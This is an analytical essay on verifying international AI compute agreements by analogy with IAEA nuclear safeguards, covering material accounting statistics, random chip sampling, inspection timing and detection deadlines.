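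Inspectors commonly plan how many items to check using one of three detection probabilities, which the IAEA glossary lists as high (90 per cent), medium (50 per cent) and low (20 per cent). Even at the low level, four independent checks, one each quarter, have a 59 per cent chance of catching a diversion that stays visible all year. The glossary gives 1 per cent as an example of a false alarm rate, which is kept low because inspectors have to investigate each alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives SAGSI's guidelines from the 1970s as 90 to 95 per cent detection with 5 per cent false alarms.

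The IAEA now sets its performance targets state by state, in plans called State-level safeguards approaches, so the same kind of plant can receive more attention in one country than in another. Where the Agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may inspect some declared plants less intensively, on the reasoning that the state would have nowhere to process any material it diverted from them. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) objects that this reasoning fails if the Agency has missed a secret plant in the country, or if someone sends the material to another country for processing.

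### Material unaccounted for

Balancing missed thefts against false alarms is hardest at plants that handle powders and liquids, where some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal. The IAEA combines the errors in all the measurements used to calculate the MUF into one standard deviation, which describes the typical size of the MUF at a plant from which no material has been taken.

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard deviation of its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kilograms. That is ten significant quantities. Even if nobody stole anything, the books would be off by more than 80 kilograms, in either direction, about one year in three.

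To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspector can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kilograms. A state that took exactly 132 kilograms would escape detection half the time, because the errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For the inspector to catch the theft nine times in ten, the loss must be 1.28 standard deviations larger, or about 234 kilograms in total, which is 29 significant quantities.

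Moving the threshold changes the chance of an alarm as follows:

| Alarm threshold | Nothing missing (false alarm) | 8 kg missing | 80 kg missing | 234 kg missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 186 kg | 1% | 1.3% | 9% | 73% |
| 132 kg | 5% | 6% | 26% | 90% |
| 67 kg | 20% | 23% | 56% | 98% |

An alarm is barely more likely when one significant quantity is missing than when nothing is, whichever threshold the inspector chooses. To catch a loss of eight kilograms nine times in ten, the inspector would have to raise the alarm unless the books showed a surplus of at least 95 kilograms, and would accuse honest operators 88 per cent of the time. Better measurement would solve the problem, but only if the standard deviation fell to about 2.7 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent of what the plant handles.

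An operator can exploit this uncertainty without forging anything. The operator removes material, truthfully records what is left, and relies on the shortfall being mistaken for measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The operator can also reduce the apparent shortfall by overstating how much plutonium went into waste, unless someone verifies those entries.

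### Why large plants miss the goal

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 1990 that the IAEA could not meet its own goal at plants that separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Lyman recounts the calculation for Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. With a 1 per cent measurement error and one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss the accounts could reveal with a 95 per cent chance of detection and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm was 246 kilograms of plutonium.

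The Agency had already acknowledged as much. For a time it judged large plants by a relaxed standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could actually detect. By 1991 its criteria no longer included the term. Lyman says one could read this as a tightening of standards or as a way to hide an embarrassing number.

Fifteen years after Miller, Lyman found little improvement. The IAEA's expected measurement error for such plants was still 1 per cent in 2001, and several plants had since accumulated large discrepancies. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994. The operator believed the material was stuck in the equipment, but its instruments could measure the residue only to within about 15 per cent, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open.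 It eventually spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 it announced the discrepancy was below 10 kilograms.

At Thorp, a British plant, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium into the building, and nobody noticed for eight months. Accounting eventually revealed the problem before any safety instrument did, but by then the loss had reached almost 24 significant quantities.

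Defenders of safeguards can reply that the IAEA does not depend on an annual balance. One additional measure is to draw up balances more often, using estimates of the material still in the pipes, so that less material passes through between them and the errors are smaller. Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, modelled this for an American plant. In the area where the plant separates plutonium chemically, an inspector with good data would detect the loss of eight kilograms as follows, with 5 per cent false alarms per balance:

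| Time covered by the balance | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% |
| 30 days | 82% |
| 180 days | 25% |
| 360 days | 20% |

Weekly balances are good at detecting a sudden theft of eight kilograms, though with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each balance, they would produce two or three false alarms a year. A state that removed the same amount slowly would be much harder to catch, which Hakkila and colleagues call a remaining problem.

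The other additional measures are seals and cameras. Hakkila and colleagues estimated that sensors on every opening of the plutonium store would have a better than 95 per cent chance of detecting the removal of eight kilograms if it took ten days or less, but only a 19 per cent chance if it took a year. Kuperman and colleagues say the IAEA increasingly relies on such devices. They consider the devices a useful complement but doubt that they can replace better accounting, because inspectors cannot film or seal every pipe, valve and pump.

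If two independent measures each miss half of all thefts, together they miss a quarter, so several weak measures can add up to a strong one. The critics are right that the accounts alone fall far short at the largest plants. That doesn't show that the whole system does, but nobody has shown that it reaches 90 per cent either. Hakkila and colleagues knew of no sound way to calculate how the measures depend on each other, and Lyman had seen no report claiming that the detection goals could be met at Rokkasho.

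### From weighing to counting

A fuel assembly or a sealed cask is an item, which an inspector can identify and count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes the simple methods nuclear inspectors rely on to verify items: they look, count, use tape measures, and tip cans to feel whether the weight is right. If a store should hold 200 assemblies and holds 199, measurement error cannot explain the missing one. The IAEA evaluates material unaccounted for (MUF) statistically only at plants that handle material in bulk.

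Chips are items too. Each has a serial number and is either in its rack or not. If a site declares 100,000 accelerators and the inspector finds 99,900, the operator has to account for 100 particular chips. Some may have failed or been sent for repair, but the inspector can ask to see the broken chip or the repair record, whereas the operator of a plutonium plant can only say that the missing material is stuck in the pipes.

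Computing time is more like plutonium in a pipe. The forbidden run would use about 0.8 per cent of the illustrative site's yearly chip-days. If the inspector could reconcile the site's declared work with its capacity to a standard deviation of 1 per cent, as at the plutonium plant, and accepted 5 per cent false alarms, the chance of detecting the run would be about 20 per cent. The smallest diversion the inspector could catch nine times in ten would be 1.07 million chip-days, enough for more than three such runs.

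A digital counter can count clock cycles exactly, so most of the uncertainty would come from the inspector's judgement of how many useful operations those cycles produced and what they were for. A data centre also has equivalents of plutonium in waste, such as failed jobs, restarts and time when chips sat idle. An operator could exaggerate all of these to hide a training run.

If every governed accelerator reports its work reliably unless someone has altered it, the inspector no longer has to estimate the computing time. The inspector only has to establish that nobody has altered the chips. Each chip either has been altered or has not, and the inspector does not need to examine all 100,000 of them.

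### How many chips to check

The number of random checks follows from this formula:

n ≈ (N − (r − 1)/2)(1 − β^(1/r))

Here n is the number of chips to check, N is the number at the site, r is the number the state has altered, and β is the chance of finding no altered chips that the inspector is willing to accept. The formula assumes that a check always recognises an altered chip and never flags an unaltered one.

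The formula comes from β, the probability that the inspector's sample misses every altered chip. If the inspector checks n of N chips, the sample misses the first altered chip with probability (N − n)/N. If it misses the first, it misses the second with probability (N − n − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all r altered chips. Multiplying these fractions gives β. Replacing the r different denominators with their average, N − (r − 1)/2, gives β ≈ (1 − n/(N − (r − 1)/2))^r, and solving for n gives the formula. The IAEA's glossary has a simpler version, n = N(1 − β^(1/r)), which gives a sample one chip larger in most of the cases below.

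If the state has altered 3,000 chips, enough to finish the forbidden run in 96 days, each random check has a 97 per cent chance of landing on a sound chip. The chance that 76 checks in a row all do so is just under 10 per cent. Other numbers of altered chips give these sample sizes:

| Altered chips, out of 100,000 | Checks for 90% detection | For 50% | For 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 76 | 23 | 8 |
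| 300 | 764 | 231 | 75 |
| 30 | 7,388 | 2,284 | 741 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

A team of inspectors could plausibly check 76 chips in one visit. The number of checks needed depends almost entirely on the fraction of chips altered, so at a site with a million accelerators, the inspector would need about 767 checks to find at least one of 3,000 altered chips. When the forbidden run gets smaller or the chips get faster, the state needs to alter fewer chips, so the inspector has to check more.

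Using fewer chips for longer does not help the state much. About 800 chips could complete the run in a year, and a single sample of 76 would probably include none of them. But if the alterations stayed visible, an inspector who took a fresh sample of 76 every quarter would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip over the year.

Nuclear inspectors often have to find a single altered item among many. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) describes a German store for spent fuel with room for 125 loaded casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements with about five kilograms of plutonium apiece, so a state would need to open only one cask. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding the broken seal, inspectors would have to check 113 of the 125. Each check takes five minutes and a day's visit leaves two or three hours for checking, so they can check about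 30. Chips are easier to sample because each one contributes so little to a training run that the state has to alter thousands.

### When the check makes mistakes

The IAEA separates the chance of picking a faulty item from the chance of recognising it, and the detection probability combines the two. If an examination recognises only half of the altered chips it is used on, 76 checks give a 68 per cent chance of detection. The inspector would need 153 checks to get back to 90 per cent, or 1,523 if the state had altered only 300 chips. Engineers would have to judge what a physical examination can reveal, but on these numbers, one that misses half of the altered chips only doubles the number of checks needed.

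That conclusion depends on the examination missing altered chips at random, which may not be the case when a state is doing the tampering. An examination that catches half of altered chips might always catch one method of tampering and never catch another. A state with its own laboratory could try both methods on its own chips and use the one that goes undetected. The detection probability would then be zero however many chips the inspector checked. It may therefore be worth spending more on varied and secret methods of examination than on larger samples.

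Larger samples make false accusations more likely. If the examination wrongly flags one sound chip in a thousand, a sample of 76 at an honest site has a 7 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. With a sample of 764, the chance is 53 per cent. To keep the chance at 5 per cent with the larger sample, the examination could wrongly flag only about one sound chip in 15,000.

The inspector could raise the alarm only after two flags. In the case with 300 altered chips and 764 checks, this would cut the chance of a false alarm from 53 to 18 per cent, but the chance of raising the alarm at a cheating site would also fall, from 95 to 81 per cent. A better remedy is to re-examine the flagged chip with a slower, more reliable method. The IAEA already divides its samples in a similar way, using quick methods on many items and the most precise measurements on a few, and it takes an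 additional sample when something looks wrong. Chips suit this approach because the inspector can set a flagged chip aside and take it to a laboratory, if the state agrees to release it.

### Estimates for large training runs

The idea of policing AI training by sampling chips goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under this proposal, each chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a record of every training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints on a random sample of chips matched the records. They would also confirm each chip's serial number and look for tampering. A sample containing just one chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose the run.

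Shavit's formula resembles the one above, with an allowance for chips that took part in the run but happened to save no fingerprint. At an average of one fingerprint every ten days, about 5 per cent of chips would save none in a month. Shavit assumes H100 chips working at their full nominal speed, which favours the cheat, and a 90 per cent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. The number of checks per year depends on the size of the run and how many chips the owner has:

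| Training run | Operations | Checks per year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1×10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6×10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion parameters | 1.3×10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |

The projected model with 280 billion parameters takes almost 10^25 operations, so it is close to the illustrative case. For an owner of 100,000 chips, 771 checks a year is about 63 a month. That monthly figure is slightly lower than 76 because a run that finishes within a month needs about 3,800 chips.

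These figures are for runs of at least twice the stated size. A fingerprint from the first half of such a run doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped at the limit. To enforce a limit of 10^25 strictly, the inspector would have to plan for runs half as large, which would take about 1,500 checks a year.

A state could also spread one training run over many firms, each contributing a few chips. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as a single stock and sampling from it. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations anywhere would take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 in 2021.

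The comparison is encouraging but depends heavily on its inputs. Nobody has shown that an inspector can examine four or five chips each working day well enough to catch a state laboratory's work. A limit of 10^24 operations, as in the treaty draft discussed earlier, would need roughly ten times as many checks and inspectors. Shavit also accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. The 90 per cent applies only to chips the owner lets the inspector monitor.

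### How much certainty is enough

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats the required level of certainty as a political choice and proposes no number. Harack and colleagues point out that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles came fairly close, but only after years of negotiation and with a tight focus on one kind of activity. Governments have to weigh certainty against time, cost and the risk of exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues think governments could adjust the level quite finely for chips, because inspectors can combine many technical tools and use each one more or less intensively. They are less hopeful about agreements that rely on watching people.

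They also ask how worried an inspector should be if a foolproof system covered 80 per cent of a state's chips, and answer that it depends on the agreement's purpose. At the illustrative site, the inspector should probably worry, because the remaining 20,000 chips could complete the forbidden run in about two weeks and a state that intended to cheat would use those. Perfect certainty about most of the chips would then be worth less than a 50 per cent chance of detection across all of them.

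Game theory, the mathematics of conflicts in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, offers one way to work out how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Krieger and Avenhaus (2018), in *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, suppose that a state gains d if it cheats undetected, loses b if inspectors catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If p is the probability of detection, cheating is worth (1 − p)d − pb on average. When p is greater than d/(b + d), this value is negative and the state does better to comply.

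If the chance of detection is 90 per cent, a state complies as long as its possible gain is less than nine times its possible loss. For it to comply at 50 per cent, the loss has to exceed the gain, and at 20 per cent the loss has to be more than four times the gain. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret model, and only mild sanctions if caught, might not be deterred even at 90 per cent.

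Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into this formula. Avenhaus and Krieger say that practitioners have never estimated the gains and losses for nuclear safeguards, and they use the time to detection as a substitute. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which both sides want to avoid, as Avenhaus and Canty note in *Inspector Leadership* (1996). A state that expects an accusation whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply.

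Views differ on how many false alarms to accept. In 2005 Lyman argued that safeguards should be more sensitive, since people had come to tolerate false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2014 Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman warned that operators who hear too many alarms may ignore them or even switch the system off. The 2014 warning seems more relevant to chips, because a false accusation between rival powers could end the agreement.

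### Why inspections should be unpredictable

The sampling formula gives a 90 per cent detection probability only if every chip has the same chance of selection. Suppose the illustrative site has ten halls and the operator knows which one the inspector will visit. The operator can put all the altered chips in the other nine, and the detection probability falls to zero. Checking every fifth chip on the list has the same weakness if the operator knows where the count begins. The state should have to commit to a list of chips before the inspector draws serial numbers from it at random.

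An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can return borrowed chips or fix records before they arrive. Surprise visits prevent this only if the operator also doesn't know how many to expect.

If inspectors make exactly four visits a year, in months drawn at random, the fourth visit will be over by the end of August in about one year in seven. The operator then knows that no inspector will come until January, which leaves more than enough time for a 96-day training run. Krieger and Avenhaus find that, for this reason, a fixed number of inspections has no deterrent effect in their model if the operator knows the number. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses the same kind of contest stage by stage, and the inspector's best strategy at each stage depends on how many periods and inspections are left.

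The inspectorate can solve this by fixing the average number of visits instead. If it decides each month by a random draw with a one-in-three chance of a visit, it will still average four visits a year, but a recent visit will no longer make one the next month less likely. Over any three months, the chance of at least one visit is 70 per cent. The workload would be uneven, however. More than one year in six would bring six or more visits, and the inspectorate would need the staff and the legal right to make them.

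An inspectorate for chips has to keep secret only which serial numbers it draws. It could publish its monthly odds, its sample size and its method for making the draw. A state could then work out its chance of being caught, which it would need to know to be deterred. Avenhaus and Canty study games in which the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance, and they treat this as a way to deter violations.

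## How soon a diversion must be found

Inspectors who are certain to detect missing plutonium still fail if the state builds a bomb with it first. The safeguards objective therefore calls for "timely" detection, and the IAEA has separate terms for how quickly a state could convert diverted material for use in a bomb and how quickly inspectors should detect the diversion.

Conversion time is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Detection time is the longest that a diversion may go unnoticed. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary advises that detection time should roughly match conversion time. A timeliness goal is the target detection time for a category of material, and inspectors use it to decide how often to visit. The goal for plutonium metal is one month, although its conversion time is seven to ten days.

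| Material the state takes | Conversion time | Timeliness goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, fresh fuel mixtures or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

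The conversion times assume that the state already has the workshops, has practised by making dummy parts from a substitute metal, and has built and tested every part of the bomb that contains no nuclear material. They exclude the time needed to move the stolen material to the workshop and to assemble the weapon.

### How the IAEA applies the goals today

The 2022 glossary keeps the conversion times from 2001, but its chapter on safeguards concepts no longer lists the three goals. Even in 2001, the Agency could accept longer detection times in a state once it had concluded that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. To reach that conclusion, it needed an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

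The IAEA now treats detection time as a planning parameter, an estimate of the time available to detect a step on an "acquisition path". An acquisition path is a sequence of steps that would give a state one significant quantity in metal form. On one such path, the state takes spent fuel from a declared store, separates the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and makes the metal at a secret site. Planners identify the plausible paths in a particular country and set a performance target for them, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

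The IAEA still relies mainly on its older Safeguards Criteria for states without such a plan. These rules, from 1988 to 1995, derive the deadlines from conversion times and assume that any state might have the means to process what it diverts. The newer plans are internal documents, so outsiders cannot easily check how long a diversion might go unnoticed in a given country. The published goals were not a reliable guide either. In 2005 Cochran noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

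### Cochran's objection to the one-month goal

Cochran argues that one month is too long a deadline for detecting a loss of separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, because a state could finish the weapon parts before inspectors were due to notice. Cochran also considers a month too short for diplomatic pressure to work, or even for IAEA staff to prepare a report for the Agency's Board of Governors and the Board to report to the United Nations Security Council.

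Cochran tested the IAEA's estimate of seven to ten days for metal by reconstructing the last weeks of work on the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge in Tennessee supplied the uranium and had produced about 67 kilograms by 14 July 1945, only three more than the bomb contained. Shipments to the laboratory at Los Alamos took about two days. The last six finished parts left by air on the morning of 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less.

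This supports the estimate only indirectly, because the nine days cover only the final parts, and Los Alamos had been receiving uranium in batches for about a year. But the Hiroshima bomb was a gun-type weapon that used far more uranium than one significant quantity. A design that compresses 25 kilograms of uranium would need only one or two parts, so a prepared state could plausibly work as fast today.

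Cochran thinks several of the other conversion times are too generous. Turning a plutonium compound into metal takes only a few days in a small shielded workshop, so three weeks is too long. For irradiated fuel, Cochran accepts one to three months unless the state already runs a plant that separates plutonium. Such a state could quietly take separated plutonium from the plant, which would shorten the conversion time to one to three weeks. An Oak Ridge study estimated that a state without a plant could build a crude one in four to six months and produce its first ten kilograms of plutonium about a week after starting it. Most of the delay is therefore construction time, which the IAEA's estimates exclude.

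For low enriched uranium, a small secret enrichment plant could cut the time to weeks or months. A plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year might occupy only 500 square metres. The state could avoid more than 80 per cent of the enrichment work by feeding the plant diverted reactor fuel instead of natural uranium.

One defense of the one-month goal is that few states are as well prepared as the IAEA assumes, and that transport and assembly add time. Another is that late detection can still deter if the punishment is severe enough. Both are reasonable, but the IAEA assumes states are well prepared because it often cannot rule out secret workshops. And a government that already has a bomb when inspectors catch it may find the punishment easier to bear.

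Cochran wants the goals set at the low end of the conversion times, but doesn't expect that to solve the problem. Even if inspectors noticed a theft of plutonium metal at once, other governments would have little more than a week to act. Because no inspection schedule can give enough warning in such cases, Cochran concludes that states without nuclear weapons should not possess a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which would keep them further from a finished weapon.

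### Abrupt and protracted diversion

The timeliness goals concern only abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of material in a single action. The IAEA may also call a smaller diversion abrupt if it removes a large fraction of the declared stock. In a protracted diversion, the state takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the material balance period. Inspectors look for abrupt diversion by checking the stock between annual stocktakings, and for protracted diversion by evaluating the balance over the whole period.

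An abrupt diversion of chips would mean switching a large part of a data centre to a forbidden training run that lasts days or weeks. A protracted diversion would use a small part for many months. At the illustrative site, for example, about 800 chips could complete the forbidden run in a year. The state could instead use every chip there for about 11 minutes a day, although it would lose some of that time loading and saving the model.

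A large diversion is easier to find, but the inspector has less time to find it. If the state has altered 10,000 of the site's chips, an inspector needs only 22 random checks for a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, compared with 76 if it has altered 3,000. The difficulty with an abrupt diversion is arriving before the run ends, whereas a protracted diversion leaves plenty of time but few altered chips to find.

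Timing also weakens some of the earlier results for protracted diversion. Quarterly samples of 76 chips have a 91 per cent chance of catching the 800-chip diversion during the year. But if inspectors visit at the end of each quarter, the last visit comes as the diversion finishes. The chance of catching it before then is 84 per cent, and the chance of catching it with at least half the year left is 70 per cent.

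### How much warning an inspector of chips would have

The nearest counterpart to conversion time is the length of the forbidden run. A prepared state would already have written the software, collected the data and rehearsed on smaller runs that the agreement allows, just as the IAEA assumes a state has practised on dummy bomb parts. The forbidden run would then take only as long as the diverted chips need to do the computation.

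For plutonium, the conversion time depends on the form of the material. A state that takes twice as much can make more bombs, but its first bomb will not be ready in half the time. A state that diverts twice as many chips can roughly halve its training time, so it can choose how much warning to give. The following figures for the illustrative run of 290,000 chip-days assume that inspectors visit every 30 days and that the state begins just after a visit:

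| Chips diverted | Length of the run | Visits before it ends | Time left after the next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 362 days | 12 | 332 days |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 3 | 66 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 0 | None |
| 100,000 | Under 3 days | 0 | None |

Monthly visits would be frequent enough for a diversion of 3,000 chips, but slightly too infrequent for one of 10,000. Surprise visits would help only a little with the 10,000-chip run. If inspectors made an average of four a year, at random times, they would have about a 27 per cent chance of arriving during that run, and about a 3 per cent chance of arriving during a forbidden run that used the whole site.

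Other governments also need time to respond, so a warning is useful only if detection and response together take less time than the run. Suppose governments could agree on a response and carry it out in 30 days, which may be optimistic. With monthly visits that never missed an altered chip, the warning would come in time only for diversions of up to about 4,800 chips. Even if inspectors learned of every diversion immediately, the limit would rise only to about 9,600, because a run on more chips would finish before the response took effect.

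Inspectors could get more warning if a state had to tamper with its chips physically. If the state had to open them one by one and its laboratory could alter 50 a day, preparing 3,000 would take 60 days, and an inspector could find the first altered chips long before the training run began. This is one of the better arguments for tamper-evident chips, but it holds only if the state must alter each chip individually.

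### Continuous reporting

Since visits cannot keep up with the fastest diversions, several proposals have the chips report remotely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, compares inspections with remote reporting in its *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report. It notes that inspectors could start counting chips, looking for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology, but they would need access to the data centres, and thus a more detailed agreement. Remote reporting would need chips with suitable mechanisms, or extra hardware attached to existing ones.

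Harack and colleagues describe one form of remote reporting, the "liveness ping". The verifier sends each chip a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, and only a chip that still holds its original secret key can answer. A state that took the chip offline to alter it would miss some challenges. A licence that the chip must renew often would work similarly, since a late renewal request could prompt an inspection. The licensing body could stop the owner from stockpiling licences by requiring the chip to answer a fresh challenge at each renewal.

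Chips also stop answering for innocent reasons. If one in 20 failed each year, the illustrative site would lose about 14 a day, so inspectors could not treat each failure as a violation. It would be much more suspicious if 3,000 chips stopped answering at once. A cheating state would therefore try to make it look as if the diverted chips were still answering. If it had copied their secret keys, it could use another device to answer for them. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors guard against this by watching the chips being made and installed.

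Remote reports can therefore cut the time to detection from weeks to seconds, but only while the reports are accurate. Inspectors would still have to check for tampering in person. If a state falsified the reports, the detection time would again depend on how often inspectors visited.

Resolving an alarm also takes time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA often responds to certain ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's entire inventory, which is slow and costly. At the rate Shavit assumes, 1,000 chips per inspector per year, fully examining the illustrative site would take 100 inspectors one year. An agreement that relied on rapid alarms would need a much quicker way to confirm them, such as letting inspectors demand to see a few specified chips within a day.

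### Who wants a delay, and how to make delay safer

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Daley argues that a system that finds a forbidden run only after the state has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Shavit's proposal to sample chips has this limitation, because it aims to catch a run within 30 days of its end. Detection after the run may still deter a state that fears exposure, but it doesn't give other governments a chance to stop the run. Daley calls for chips to report on a run while it is happening, with a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity and penalties that increase in steps.

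Faster reporting can give away sensitive information about the inspected state. Daley points out that even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a record of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could keep the reports and learn more from them later with better analytical tools. The state may respond by limiting what it reports, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access.

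Harack and colleagues divide the process into four moments:

1. The state carries out the computing to which the rules apply.
2. It gives the verifier a fixed record of what it did, which it cannot later change.
3. The verifier checks the record.
4. Other parties enforce the rules if the check reveals a violation.

The verifier generally wants short gaps between these moments, since a state may be breaking the rules in the meantime. The inspected state may prefer longer gaps, because its information will be less sensitive by the time anyone sees it. Both may still accept short gaps if being able to respond quickly to each other's conduct makes the agreement more stable. Technical limits can also force a delay. For example, it may not be feasible to check every use of a trained model as it happens.

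One proposal would make late checking less dangerous. The hardware would encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from the state and one from the verifier, so that neither could read or use the model alone. The verifier would release its key after checking in a neutral data centre that the training run was lawful. The state would have a strong incentive to cooperate, because it would have spent a great deal on a model it could not yet use.

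Under that arrangement, a check could come a month after the run ended and still be in time. Nuclear safeguards have no close equivalent, because inspectors cannot keep finished weapon parts unusable until they have checked them. But this protection works only if the hardware encrypts everything that leaves it. A state that had broken the chips' security could save an unencrypted copy, so the double lock works best against a state that follows the procedure but lies about what it trained.

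### A deadline that gets shorter

The IAEA could publish the same conversion times in 2001 and 2022 because the underlying chemistry and metalworking had changed little. A deadline for detecting diverted chips would go out of date sooner. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every 8.4 months, the central estimate discussed earlier, a model that takes 96 days to train on 3,000 of the illustrative chips today would take 13 days in two years. Inspectors visiting monthly could catch the 96-day run on any of about three visits, but the 13-day run could fall between visits.

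The growth of computing has a similar effect on agreements between rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop making their AI more capable. One is six months behind the other and may secretly resume work. The leading country has to discover this and restart its own programme before its rival catches up, so the condition is:

time to detection + time to restart < time to catch up

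Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability had stayed the same. Discovering cheating ten months after it began would be early enough if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

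Gan also shows that detection becomes less likely as the time available shrinks. If monitoring produces m findings a month on average when a country is cheating, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is just enough to deter the follower. With 12 months available, monitoring must average about 0.032 findings a month to reach that chance. With 5.7 months, the same monitoring has only a 17 per cent chance of catching the follower in time, so it would have to produce roughly twice as many findings a month to preserve deterrence.

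The numbers deserve little weight, because Gan chose the countries' gains and losses for illustration and there is no evidence for some of them. The model also assumes that overtaking the paused rival brings a decisive advantage, but in Gan's own simulation, if the leader waits until the end of a three-year pause, the follower overtakes it for a time and the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. It takes fewer assumptions to show that a fixed inspection interval will eventually be too long if a forbidden project can finish sooner each year. An agreement would therefore need a schedule for shortening its timeliness goal, just as it would need one for lowering its limit on computing.

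### When the state already has a model

These calculations assume that the state has to train a model from scratch. A state that already has a suitable model, either stolen or trained before the agreement began, can put it to a forbidden use at once, so the warning time may be close to zero. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model undetectably, and can run it on consumer graphics cards because running a model needs much less communication between chips than training one.

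A state that wants to adapt its model would need a little longer. Fine-tuning a model trained with 10^25 operations would take under 2,900 chip-days, which is about a day on 3,000 chips or about 40 minutes on the whole illustrative site. Extra computing at run time could also improve the model's results without further training. Daley therefore considers training runs useful to monitor in the near term, but not permanently.

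A lawful training run can also shorten the warning time. Suppose a state openly trains a model with 9×10^24 operations, just under the limit of 10^25, and keeps a copy. It could reach the limit with another 29,000 chip-days, which 3,000 chips could supply in less than ten days. Cochran describes a similar danger at declared enrichment plants, where a state could use lawfully made low enriched uranium as the starting material for a bomb. In some plants, operators could switch to weapon-grade production by changing valve connections from the control room.

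Nuclear inspectors can allow for this head start because they can measure how much enriched uranium a state has. Inspectors could not make a comparable inventory of models, because a state can copy the files. The parties could apply the double lock to every new model above a certain size, including lawful ones, so that nobody could secretly continue training it. A timeliness goal for training is of little use for models that already exist. At best, inspectors could try to notice a forbidden use soon after it began, when most of the harm might still lie ahead.

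### Flaws that every chip shares

A state could divert a whole site suddenly if it did not have to break into each of the 100,000 chips by hand. Chips of the same model share a design and usually much of their low-level software, so a mistake in the licence check or in the way chips verify signed instructions could affect all of them. A state with the manufacturer's stolen signing key could likewise produce instructions that every chip would accept as genuine. In either case, a single success could let the state unlock every chip through software.

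Such an attack undermines several parts of the case for tamper evidence. Its cost no longer rises with the number of chips, nobody has to open an enclosure, and inspectors may find nothing wrong in a physical examination. Examining a larger sample would not help if the attack left no mark. The state could also discover the flaw years in advance and keep it secret. The warning time would begin only when the state used the flaw, and the forbidden run could be over in less than three days.

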